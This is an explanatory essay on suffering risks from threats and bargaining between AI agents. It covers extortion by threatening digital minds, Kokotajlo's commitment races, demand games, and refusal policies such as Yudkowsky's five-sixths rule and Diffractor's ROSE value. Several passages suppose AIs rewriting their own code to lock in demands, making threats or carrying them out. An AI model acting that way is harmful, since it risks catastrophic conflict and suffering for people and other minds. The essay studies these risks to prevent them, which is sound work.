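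The threat ratio determines how wide a range of demands Alice can choose from. To satisfy Baumann's other two conditions, she must demand more than the threat costs her and less than half the harm it does to Bob. If a dollar is worth the same to both of them, such a demand exists only if *t* is above 2, which makes his condition that *t* exceed 1 redundant. With *t* at 20, she can demand anything between $500 and $5,000.

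Altruism can make *t* very large. Bob's concern for a suffering mind doesn't depend on what the mind costs to run, so if computing becomes cheap enough for Alice to run one for a cent, *t* rises to 2,000.

### How large a threat Alice would choose

Baumann doesn't expect threateners always to make their threats as large as possible, even if they can threaten as many minds as they like. A larger threat from Alice lowers *r*₁ as well as *r*₂, because it would take more of her resources to carry out. He would still like to see a better formal account.

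Suppose Alice demands $1,000 and carries out her threat if the target refuses, paying $1 for each mind she makes suffer. If she threatens 100 minds, 30% of targets refuse and she makes $670 on average. If she threatens 500, 10% refuse and she makes $850. If she threatens 2,000, 8% refuse and she makes $760, so of the three, threatening 500 earns her the most. Although fewer targets refuse the larger threats, the average number of minds that suffer per threat rises from 30 to 50 to 160.

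The best size for Alice's threat depends on why people refuse. If they doubt that she is serious, threatening more harm may persuade them to pay, because even a small chance of that harm would be worse than meeting the demand. If they have sworn never to pay, a larger threat only makes their refusal cost her more. It may also be less credible, since she would lose more by carrying it out. The best size also depends on the price of each mind. At one cent each, 2,000 minds would cost her only $20, and the largest of the three threats would be the most profitable.

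The size of a threat should also depend on what the target can give. If Bob has $10,000, Alice gains nothing by threatening more than it takes to make him hand it over. Astronomical threats make sense only if the stakes are astronomical too, or if doing more harm takes almost no extra resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly have in mind a period before widespread space settlement, when groups bargain over claims to resources that nobody has reached yet, so the stakes could include whole galaxies.

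Baumann discusses two other influences in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. If threats take a lot of resources to prepare, fewer agents will make them, but those that do may make larger threats and demands. Several extortionists might also threaten the same target, each trying to outdo the others with a larger threat. The target couldn't meet all their demands, so some would probably carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively doubts that such "threat auctions" would work well, because a target with many potential threateners has more reason to refuse them all.

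### Shared values

Alice's threat is cheap only because she doesn't mind the suffering. If she disliked each suffering mind as much as losing $4, each one would cost her the equivalent of $5 in total, and *t* would fall from 20 to 4. Carrying out a threat against 500 minds would then cost her the equivalent of $2,500, so a demand for $1,000 would be profitable only if fewer than 29% of targets refused.

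This is probably an obstacle for most human threateners, and Baumann considers bringing agents' values closer together a potentially promising way to make threats less attractive. But an AI may not share our dislike of suffering. DiGiovanni notes that most goals an agent could have place no weight on suffering.

Allies who share Bob's values can help him punish Alice, though their power matters more than their number. But *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that spreading your values makes extortionists more likely to target them. If ten altruists care about the same minds and Alice threatens all ten, each may refuse in the hope that the others will give in. This makes the threat less attractive to Alice, but if she makes it anyway, it is more likely to end in suffering.

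### Whether digital minds can suffer

The argument loses most of its scale if digital minds cannot suffer. DiGiovanni calls the idea that they could philosophically controversial. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) argues that digital suffering is at least plausible in principle, because if a brain's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job, it would be hard to identify a point at which the brain stopped being sentient.

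He adds that several popular theories of consciousness allow for artificial sentience, including global workspace theory and integrated information theory. Integrated information theory helps Alice less than this suggests, because its leading proponents tie consciousness to a system's physical structure and deny that a program on an ordinary computer could be conscious.

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) ranks AI suffering as the most significant of four major risks connected with AI consciousness, because of how many AIs might suffer and how badly. But it rates the risk as low if AIs are not conscious.

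Whether the threat works, however, depends on how likely Bob thinks it is that the minds can suffer. If he puts the chance at one in ten, he will give up only $2 to spare each one, and *t* falls from 20 to 2. Alice could make up for this by running ten times as many minds, but that would cost her ten times as much. If Bob pays to save minds that feel nothing, Alice has taken his money with a threat that would have hurt no one. If he wrongly thinks the minds can't suffer, he will refuse to pay, and they will suffer if Alice has misjudged his opinion and committed herself to carrying out the threat.

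Alice could use animals instead, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example. DiGiovanni reports that the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, so people can already cause suffering on a huge scale. But animals need food and space and take time to breed, so it would be far harder to multiply them by a million at short notice.

### Hiding what one cares about

Alice can't aim a threat at Bob's values if she doesn't know what they are. She might threaten to burn a forest when he cares only about animals on farms. A badly aimed threat does him less harm for the same cost to her, so *t* falls and *r*₂ rises. (Baumann writes that hiding one's values would lower *r*₂, but by his own formula it rises.)

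Secrecy is difficult for an altruist, though. If Bob wants others to treat animals better, he has to tell them so, and if he offers to pay them for it, he also reveals how much he cares. An AI that lets others inspect its goals to show that it will keep its promises also reveals those goals to extortionists. Developers who publish the values they train into their systems have already disclosed some of this information. Another possible defense is to give the AI a harmless surrogate goal that attracts the threats instead.

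Bob could also own things that are of no use to Alice, such as a PhD, which is Baumann's example. Even if Alice could erase Bob's PhD and all memory of it at the press of a button, she couldn't extort him if he had nothing she wanted. But an altruist with real influence usually has money, computing power or votes, and Alice could also demand that he do something rather than give her something.

### Who would make and carry out such threats

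DiGiovanni mentions two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable. There is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have reason to pursue goals other than increasing suffering. The second reason is weaker against threats, because a threatener doesn't need to want suffering. It only needs to want something else from someone who hates suffering. (Spite could supply a further motive.)

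Fewer agents may have the means to make such threats than have a motive. Alice needs enough resources to cause the harm and a way to convince Bob that she will use them if he refuses. Bob must also have something that she can't simply take. An AI strong enough to cause suffering on an astronomical scale might also be strong enough to seize Bob's resources, which would leave it little reason to threaten him. Threats of this kind are therefore most plausible in a world with several powerful agents, none of which can easily overpower the others. Clifton thinks that, at first sight, the risk of conflict is lower if a single actor becomes dominant, but he warns that research on international relations complicates this view.

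Even a capable threatener may fear punishment. Baumann thinks making extortion a crime has worked reasonably well so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less confident that the law could prevent threats against values. Existing laws against blackmail typically concern harm to the victim, whereas someone threatening another's values might harm minds on their own computers. They suspect it would be very difficult to define objectively what the law should prohibit, and they aren't sure that groups with different values would agree on such a system or that it would last.

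Better prediction might also prevent threats from being carried out. If Alice could predict perfectly whether Bob would pay, she would threaten him only if he would, so she would never have to carry out the threat. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann asks whether agents who can predict each other perfectly would ever have a reason to carry out a threat. A reader replied that an agent could choose not to predict the other. Alice could commit to threatening Bob whatever his policy is, and refuse to read his source code so that his policy can't influence her. Bob could likewise commit to not paying, without reading hers. If both do this, Alice carries out the threat even though they could have predicted each other.

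### What executed threats could cost

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss threats because they are otherwise fairly hopeful about "moral trade", in which people with different values make deals that both sides consider improvements. Suppose that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a small group wants as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the small group took all the other galaxies within reach, each would get a future close to the best it could imagine.

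Executed threats could undo these gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future in which 1% of all resources go into carrying out the worst possible threats. If bad things count as much as equally large good things, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, one because those resources produce nothing good and one because they produce something bad. But if bad things count a hundred times as much, they outweigh all the good the other 99% of resources can produce, and the future is worse than nothing.

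On some other moral views, there is a limit to how good the future can be, and enough good can compensate for the bad. If such a view doesn't give bad things much weight, a rich civilisation could come close to the limit despite some executed threats. On other views, no amount of good can compensate for terrible suffering, so even a few executed threats rule out a great future. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most of the views they considered are sensitive to executed threats, and that we should try hard to prevent them even if that requires considerable sacrifice.

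The result depends on the 1% figure, which is only an assumption. If threats used up one millionth of all resources, they would reduce the future's value by only about 0.01%, even if bad things counted a hundred times as much as good things.

### How likely this is

CLR's statement is about *expected* suffering, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the suffering it would involve, so even a very unlikely outcome can account for a large share. The same applies to *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, a later overview in which the group ranked several agential s-risks among the largest in expectation.

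Baumann argues in *S-risk FAQ* that the probability of s-risks is not negligible, but he doesn't give a number. He reasons that they could come about in many unrelated ways, that each assumption behind them is plausible, and that factory farming is a smaller-scale precedent. These arguments support concern about s-risks in general better than concern about threats. Factory farming causes suffering as a by-product of producing cheap meat, not as a way to extort people who care about animals.

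DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. Baumann himself, in *Research priorities for preventing threats*, left open whether threats are the most likely route to a very bad future or whether serious threats are unlikely to be made and carried out. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't looked into threats in much depth, and report that very little has been written publicly about them, partly because people worry that spreading their research could make threats more likely.

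## The case that agents will lock in demands that clash

Neither side wants a threat to be carried out. One possible reason it happens anyway is that each side commits itself before it knows what the other has done. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that AI agents will be tempted to do this and that the results could be disastrous for everyone involved. He said he held his claims weakly, but added in September 2020 that he thought this was one of the most important problems to be working on.

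### Why commit early

The argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, which Kokotajlo, using the word narrowly, calls consequentialists. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about. If someone has made giving in better than refusing, even maliciously, it gives in.

He describes such agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation usually restrains them, but less when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough.

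A coward adapts to whatever commitments it knows about, so an agent dealing with one wants to commit first. Who counts as first depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on the date. Suppose Alice will commit in 2035 and Bob in 2040. If Alice predicts Bob's commitment and settles for what it leaves her, Bob has in effect moved first.

This gives agents a reason to think less before committing. Bob may be demanding a lot because he expects Alice to find out and give in. If she commits before she studies him, he no longer has that reason to demand a lot. If he were going to make the same demand anyway, she would lose nothing by finding out about it.

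An agent that commits early may commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Both gain by letting the pot grow, but each wants to claim it just before the other does. Similarly, all the agents would benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each can gain by committing a little sooner than the rest.

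People make rash commitments too. Hammond and colleagues mention the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose endless shrimp offer was recently blamed in part for its bankruptcy. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, though she had no way to bind herself to the threat.

### Two ideas of fairness

Agents can clash without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

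The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are well-known rules for dividing the gains from a deal. Nash's rule picks the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide, and Bob has no use for more than $50. Nash's rule gives them $50 each. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Alice gets twice as much as Bob, about $67 to his $33, because the most she could get is $100 and the most he could get is $50. If Alice has bound herself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Bob to Nash's, they demand about $117 in total, and each thinks the other is demanding more than a fair share.

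One reader of the post had seen several human groups fall into permanent retaliation because they were trying to coordinate on slightly different principles.

### A demand game

A small game shows that whether agents clash depends heavily on what they believe about each other. Two AIs have 100 units to divide, and each locks in a demand for either 40 or 60. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each AI gets what it demanded. If both demand 40, neither gets the remaining 20. If both demand 60, they fight, and each loses 100.

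An AI that demands 40 always gets it. If it demands 60 instead, and the other AI does so too with probability *p*, its average payoff is

60(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 60 − 160*p*,

which is more than 40 when *p* is below one eighth.

Suppose each AI thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will demand 60. Each then expects to get 52 on average by demanding 60, so both do, and both lose 100. Each calculated correctly but misjudged what the other would do. Kokotajlo's consequentialists could easily make this mistake, because each knows that the other is a coward and so may expect it to give in.

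If a fight costs each AI *L* instead of 100, demanding 60 is better when *p* is below 20/(60 + *L*). A more destructive fight therefore makes the AIs more cautious. As in Chicken, there is an equilibrium in which both choose at random, and each demands 60 with exactly this threshold probability:

| Loss to each AI from a fight | Threshold for demanding 60 | Chance of a fight in this equilibrium | Average loss to each AI from fights |
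|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 64 | 1.6 |
| 340 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 | 0.85 |
| 940 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.38 |

When the AIs judge each other correctly, fights become so rare as they grow more destructive that the average loss falls. Mistaken beliefs are far more dangerous. If there is a 1% chance that both AIs wrongly expect the other to give way, the average loss from these mistakes is 1 when a fight causes a loss of 100, and 9.4 when it causes a loss of 940. Such mistakes should become less common as the possible loss grows, because an AI has to be more confident to risk it. But the average loss still rises unless the mistakes become rarer as fast as the loss from a fight grows.

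### When the news comes too late

In a research agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in their successors before they can verify this, they discover the clash only when neither can do anything about it.

Suppose that verification takes an hour, and that each AI plans to lock in its demand at a random moment in the same day. If one verifies the other's commitment before locking in its own demand, it settles for 40%. The chance that they lock in within an hour of each other, and so clash, is about 8%. Now suppose both want to be first, so each picks a random moment in the first two hours. The chance of a clash rises to 75%, even though verification still takes an hour. In practice, verification could take much longer. An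 AI might change its code in moments, but checking that nobody has kept a way to change it back could take months.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that the risk of simultaneous commitments is lower when agents move in sequence. It also describes multilateral commitments, such as legal contracts, which take effect only when all the parties consent, so two incompatible demands can't both take effect this way. However, an agent that can bind itself without anyone else's consent may prefer to do that.

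### Promising to back down

An AI might reject an escape clause even if it could prevent a clash. With such a clause, each AI could demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that if others can see that an AI will back down, they can take advantage of it by making high demands, so it may prefer an unconditional commitment.

Suppose that both AIs in the demand game demand 60, and that the escape clause commits an AI to accept 40 if their demands clash. If both include the clause, both back down and get 40. If only Alice includes it, she gets 40 and Bob gets 60. If neither does, each loses 100. These payoffs are the same as in the original game, with "include the clause" replacing "demand 40". Alice therefore does better to leave the clause out if she thinks Bob has less than a one in eight chance of leaving it out, and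 both can make the same mistake as before.

Alice could make her clause stricter, so that she backs down only if Bob's commitment contains an escape clause too. If he reads this before he commits, he will include one. But the stricter clause also gives him a reason to commit without one before he reads hers, so they are racing again. They could go on adding conditions forever. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes the space of conditional commitments as recursive and potentially infinite. It also points out that agents have to reveal their strategies or source code to use such commitments, which may be impractical.

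A reader of Kokotajlo's post thought he undervalued conditional commitments. An agent could add "unless I find an agent with commitment X" to avoid being trapped by what it didn't know when it committed. Kokotajlo replied that the agent would still have to decide which exceptions to make. Thinking of the right ones could take a very long time, and meanwhile the agent might realise that a certain type of agent will threaten it whatever it commits to. A cowardly agent would then make an exception for that type.

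Another suggestion was for agents to commit only to a procedure. When they met, they would first agree on the facts and then apply a bargaining rule such as Nash's. This would let them keep learning until they met, but they would still need to have accepted the same rule.

### Whether transparency helps

If Bob can see Alice's commitments, he can give way in time to avoid a clash, but she also has more reason to commit. Which effect is stronger depends on how much he can see.

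Suppose that Bob demands 40 if he sees that Alice has locked in 60, and otherwise demands 60 half the time. If he can never see her commitment, she does better to demand 40, and they never clash. If he has an 80% chance of seeing it in time, demanding 60 leads to a clash only 10% of the time and gets her 44 on average, so she demands 60. She switches from 40 to 60 when his chance of seeing it passes 75%. At that point the risk of a clash jumps from zero to about one in eight, and it falls back to zero only as his chance of seeing it approaches 100%. So some transparency can be worse than none, even if perfect transparency is safe. (This assumes that Bob's own habits stay the same, although he has as much reason to commit early as she does.)

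Bob could also refuse to look. In the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, a reader pointed out that a driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold to counter an opponent who might throw out the steering wheel. If both drivers wear one, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is like making a commitment, because the driver binds himself to act on what he already believes and hopes the other will see this and adapt. If both drivers do this and each wrongly expects the other to be watching, they may still crash.

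Even agents that can read each other's code perfectly can clash if they have to choose their programs at the same time. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants schedule a meeting in one of three slots. Each person has a favourite slot, worth 3 to them and 1 to the other person, and the third slot is worth 1 to both. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and neither person gets anything.

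A flexible program asks for its owner's favourite slot, but gives way if the other program is one that always picks the other owner's favourite. If each person expects the other to use a flexible program, the best reply is a stubborn one that always picks their own favourite. Both then submit stubborn programs, and they never meet. The programs can read each other, but neither does anything with what it reads. Being stubborn pays better than giving in as long as the chance that the other program is stubborn is below two thirds. (DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate after such a failure.)

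Most research on program games looks for Nash equilibria. The scheduling example only requires each program to be a best reply to what its owner *believes* the other will submit, so it allows for mistaken beliefs.

Equilibrium analysis doesn't settle which deal agents should choose, either. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cites a theorem by Tennenholtz that program games can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the demand game, an AI can always get 40 by demanding it. If the two AIs could hold a lottery to decide who gets 60, any average split in which both get more than 40 could be an equilibrium, and each AI would prefer a different one.

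The transparency experiments by Duclaux and colleagues are of limited help here, because players of the Prisoner's Dilemma have one obvious way to cooperate and nothing to bargain over. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, warn that even single games between programs that read each other have counterintuitive and poorly understood outcomes. They also describe programs that can't be exploited and that give others an incentive to be cooperative and easy to read.

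### Would capable agents avoid this?

Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replied that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, which people can't do, and that others would find its commitments easier to believe. Some AIs might also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to care about their reputation. And people do threaten and fight each other, especially where there is no government to stop them. His point about credibility is the weakest for now, because language models are still hard to verify.

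He also discussed the idea that any AI gullible enough to rush into a commitment would fall for other silly "act now" arguments too, and so couldn't hurt anyone. He hoped this was true but didn't want to rely on it.

In the discussion, one reader argued that commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. Suppose two agents have $10 to split and one thinks $5 each is fair. If the other demands $6, she agrees with a probability slightly below five sixths. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing, however early the other agent committed to it. She also limits the damage by turning down a $6 demand only about one time in six.

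Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases well, but he wasn't confident that people would build them. Developers might rely on textbook theories of rationality, which tell an agent to make the best reply to whatever others do. An AI might also pick up bad ideas early on and already be in a race by the time it could improve itself.

Other readers doubted that even very capable agents would be safe. Refusing some unfair demands deters only those who adjust their demands in response. An agent may have bound itself to demanding $6 because it was afraid of losing bargaining power if it compromised. It could even punish others for thinking that $5 is fair, so as to push them towards its own idea of fairness. One participant, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to turn the five-sixths rule into a general theory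 of how to decide. (Some theorists look for such a theory in updateless decision theory.)

Another objection was that commitments reduce flexibility, so an agent that really could bind itself would be much more hesitant to do so than people are to swear oaths. Kokotajlo answered that each agent does have to weigh this loss of flexibility against the advantage of committing early. But an agent that considers only its own interests will commit earlier than would be best for everyone.

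Another reader thought raw power would matter more than bargaining skill. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be true on Earth if one AI became dominant. Otherwise, he thought agents would still face pressure to commit while they knew relatively little.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still claimed that the proposed solution would keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating to disaster.

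### Kokotajlo's later view

In later replies, Kokotajlo described the situation as extremely messy but not necessarily grim. He expected AGIs to handle it better than people do, and thought people handle it fairly well compared with naive consequentialists. Realistic agents won't start out as consequentialists in his sense unless someone builds them that way. They will probably have learned some defences against exploitation, as humans have, and the more agents have such defences, the less an agent gains from committing aggressively. In the demand game, this means raising *p* above one eighth.

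He also suggested that an AI could put off the problem by deciding not to think in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a good way of bargaining. The AI would still rely on ignorance for protection, but it wouldn't have to lock in a demand in the meantime.

Even so, commitment races remained one of his top priorities. He thought that if AGI did lead to a really nasty conflict, the most likely reasons would be that people had built naive consequentialists, knowingly or not, or that the AIs had deferred to humans who were bad at handling threats. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he argues that superintelligence is probably only a few years away. If he is right, developers don't have long to decide which commitments their systems should be able to make.

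## The case for refusing every threat

Agents get caught in commitment races because they adapt to what the other side has already committed to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped start the field of AI alignment, thinks a truly rational agent wouldn't adapt in this way. It would refuse to give in to extortion, and other capable agents would know this and hardly ever threaten it. If he is right, the risk of threats being carried out or demands clashing falls mostly on agents that reason badly.

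### Choosing a policy

Suppose Alice can predict what Bob would do and threatens him only if he would pay. Bob then does better as the sort of agent that refuses, because she leaves him alone and he loses nothing, whereas he would lose $1,000 as the sort that pays. This is true even though, once she has made a credible threat to press her button, he seems to have every reason to pay, since he would lose $1,000 by paying and $10,000 by refusing.

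The second comparison is between policies, which cover every situation an agent might face, including ones it hopes to avoid. A policy of refusal would require Bob to lose $10,000 rather than pay $1,000 if Alice threatened him. As long as Alice correctly predicts that he would refuse, she never makes the threat.

Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, an agent should pick the act with the best effects. Once Alice has threatened Bob, nothing he does can change that, so under this theory he should pay. If he saw the threat coming, he could still commit beforehand to refusing.

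Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that others may also have run or modelled. If Alice predicts Bob by working out what his procedure would choose, the procedure's output determines both her prediction and his action, so he should pick the output that is best for him overall. If the output is "refuse", she predicts a refusal and doesn't threaten him.

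Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) illustrates this with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, someone gives you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid them $100 on heads. If it lands heads, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss, being someone who pays was worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Refusing a threat can have the same structure, because Bob accepts a loss when Alice does threaten him, so that she will rarely threaten him.

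An agent that follows either theory can refuse without a contract or a locked account, because it would still choose to refuse after the threat. But Alice needs a way to know that Bob is such an agent.

Among people, a reputation for refusing can deter threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that many people feel strongly that they shouldn't give in to extortion because doing so encourages others to extort them, whereas striking a good bargain doesn't encourage anyone to harm them. The policy argument extends this to single encounters, since a threatener who can predict Bob's response doesn't need to have seen him refuse anyone before.

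### When agents disagree about what is fair

An agent can refuse Alice's button, but if it also refused every deal it thought unfair, it would lose a lot of good deals. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for a way to avoid this. He considers two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 points in total if both always cooperate, and 8 if both always defect. One program then offers a deal in which it gets 14 points and the other gets 9.

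Yudkowsky would turn down the deal that gives him 9, even though 9 is better than 8, because a program known to accept such deals will be offered nothing better. He would accept a deal that gave him 10 and the other program 11, because the other program would then get less than the 12 it could have had from the fair deal, and so would gain nothing by claiming to have a different idea of fairness. The same principle rules out giving in to blackmail, since a blackmailer whose target gives in does better than one who leaves the target alone. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post, generalises the idea to games in which each player has a set of outcomes it regards as free of exploitation.

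A deal like 10 and 11 isn't always available. Yudkowsky's later solution, from his co-written work of fiction *planecrash*, is the five-sixths rule that came up in the debate about commitment races. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Bob thinks 50 each is fair, but Alice insists on 60.

If Bob accepts with a probability just under five sixths, Alice averages slightly less than 50. He averages about 33, which is less than the 40 he was offered but much better than nothing. If she tried to keep 90, he would accept with a probability just under five ninths.

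In *planecrash*, children practise the rule by dividing sweets after solving puzzles together. Sometimes one child has worked harder than the other, so they can honestly disagree about what is fair. Nobody takes a rejection as a punishment, because everyone knows the rule. Honest disagreements still make some deals fail, about a sixth of them if Alice sincerely believes she deserves 60.

The "just under" also matters, because at exactly five sixths Alice does equally well whether she overreaches or not. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2013 post, a reader warned about "pirates", agents that do whatever is worst for others when it makes no difference to themselves. Even a slight loss from overreaching deters them.

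We can extend the rule to other demands. Suppose that Alice gets *D* if Bob meets her demand and loses *L* if he refuses, and that the fair outcome would give her *F*. If he refuses with probability *r*, her demand is worth *D*(1 − *r*) − *Lr* to her on average. This is less than *F* when

*r* > (*D* − *F*)/(*D* + *L*).

| Demand | *D* | *F* | *L* | Bob must refuse more often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
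| Alice keeps 60 of 100 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 1 time in 6 |
| Alice keeps 90 of 100 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 4 times in 9 |
| Alice insists on all of the $1,000 in Chicken | 1,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 1 time in 11 |
| Alice threatens to press her $500 button | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 2 times in 3 |
| The same threat if the button costs her $1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 times in 1,001 |

In Chicken, a crash would hurt Alice badly, so Bob can deter her by only occasionally refusing to swerve, which is far better for him than always driving on. Pressing her button, however, would do her little harm compared with the value of what she is demanding, so he has to refuse most of the time, and almost always if the harm to her is close to zero. If he has no idea how much it would harm her, he can't work out how often he can safely give in, so the simplest way to make sure she doesn't gain from the threat is to always refuse.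 An altruist is in much the same position if others can threaten to make digital minds suffer with little harm to themselves.

The calculation also has to include Alice's other opportunities. Yudkowsky notes that offering someone a worse deal does no good if they can get the same deal again from someone else. Suppose that after a refusal Alice can demand 60 from one more agent who also accepts five times in six. She now succeeds 35 times in 36 and gets about 58 on average, so she gains by overreaching. To prevent this, each agent would have to accept just under 59% of the time, which means refusing far more often than either would need to alone.

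### Settlements that don't reward threats

Yudkowsky's rule assumes that agents already have some idea of what is fair. But several well-known ways of dividing the gains from a deal reward threats. In John Nash's 1953 model, each side first commits to a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree. They then negotiate a settlement with those threats in place. If they can pay each other money, they split equally what they gain by agreeing instead of carrying out the threats.

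Alice's best threat is to press the button, which would cost her $500 and Bob $10,000. Agreeing saves them $10,500 in total, so each should end up $5,250 better off than if she pressed it. Bob therefore pays her $4,750. If the button would cost Bob $100,000, and he could go into debt, he would pay her $49,750. Building a more destructive button therefore makes Alice richer, even though she never has to press it.

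The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor has looked for settlements that don't have this problem. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses solutions that, like Nash's, rest on an imagined contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other side's, so lowering the other side's payoff is as good as raising your own.

In September 2022 Diffractor proposed an alternative called the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. With two players, it averages the results of two imagined games, with a different player moving first in each. The first player chooses an action, assuming that the other will respond in its own interest. It can then pay the other player just enough to choose what is best for the two of them together. The first player gets the most it could obtain this way, and the second gets the rest of what they could achieve by cooperating.

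If Alice moves first and presses the button, she reduces what Bob can get for himself by $10,000. But she also reduces the total available to the two of them by $10,500, so she ends up $500 worse off. She does better to leave the button alone and get nothing. She also gets nothing if Bob moves first. The ROSE value therefore gives her no payment, however destructive her button is.

This protection is much weaker when a threat is conditional on what the target does, as threats normally are. Suppose the model lets Alice set the button so that it goes off only if Bob doesn't hand over $1,000. He can now avoid the damage by paying, so the total doesn't have to fall. Alice can get $1,000 if she moves first and nothing if he does, so the ROSE value gives her the average, $500. This amount still doesn't depend on how much damage she threatens, but it does depend on how much she demands. If she can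 set the button to require $9,000, the ROSE value gives her $4,500, almost as much as she gets in Nash's model.

Settlements that resist threats can also be hard on honest sellers. A baker, for example, might have a loaf he will throw away if nobody buys it. If he alone decides whether to hand it over, the customer need pay him only about a cent under the ROSE value, because he has no use for the bread. He could agree on a price before baking, but even then he would barely cover the cost of his ingredients.

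There can also be several ROSE settlements when the players can't pay each other, and then they need a way to choose one. The ROSE value describes a settlement agents might aim for, but nobody has shown that any particular kind of agent would adopt it.

### If the threatener has already committed

Before Bob has thought about any of this, Alice might commit to pressing the button whether or not he is a refuser. His policy can then no longer influence her, and if he refuses, he just loses $10,000.

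Defenders of refusal answer that if Bob made an exception for threateners who had committed early, threateners would commit early, so he should treat such a commitment like any other threat. They would say the same about a stone with "pay or I'll fall on you" carved on it, if someone might have carved it because people give in to such stones. It also needn't matter when Bob learned of the threat, because he doesn't have to use information just because he has it.

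This is a good reason not to reward early commitments, but Alice can use the same reasoning. If she made an exception for targets who had committed to refusing, every target would commit to refusing. So she presses the button even against targets who have committed. If both follow this reasoning, she loses $500 and he loses $10,000.

Alice has to spend $500 each time she meets a refuser, so she has a reason to stop making threats once more than two thirds of targets refuse. Bob's policy costs him nothing if nobody threatens him, so a population of refusers can sustain itself.

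Unfortunately, a population of payers can sustain itself too. Suppose Bob lives among people who pay, and Alice can't tell him apart from them. She will threaten him as she threatens everyone else, and by refusing he loses $10,000 instead of $1,000. He can't fix this by reasoning better, because he needs either Alice to recognise that he won't pay or most of the others to refuse as well.

If Bob refuses every threat, nobody profits from threatening him, but some threateners may still hurt him because they mistakenly bound themselves to carry out their threats or because they enjoy hurting people.

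### What the refuser counts as a threat

An agent that refuses every threat has to decide what counts as a threat, and two such agents may disagree. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken and both refuse to give in to threats. Alice announces that she will drive straight on. Bob suggests tossing a coin to decide who swerves, and adds that if she won't agree, he will drive straight on too. She sees this as a threat, because he is proposing to hurt himself to influence her. He thinks she made the first threat, so neither gives in and they crash.

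A useful test is what the speaker would do if they were sure you would never give in. A bank that says it will repossess your house if you don't pay the mortgage would still probably repossess it, because it wants its money back. Alice would not press her button, because pressing it would only cost her $500. An agent could use this test to refuse Alice and still pay the bank, and in simple cases the test gives the same answers as a sensible baseline.

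The test is harder to apply when threateners can change what they want. Suppose Alice rewrites her goals so that she enjoys punishing people who refuse her. She would now press the button even if she were sure Bob would refuse, so her threat passes the test just as the bank's warning does. To treat the two differently, Bob has to know why she has this preference. If she acquired it to extort people, giving in would encourage others to do the same, but if she has always been vengeful, refusing her may deter nobody.

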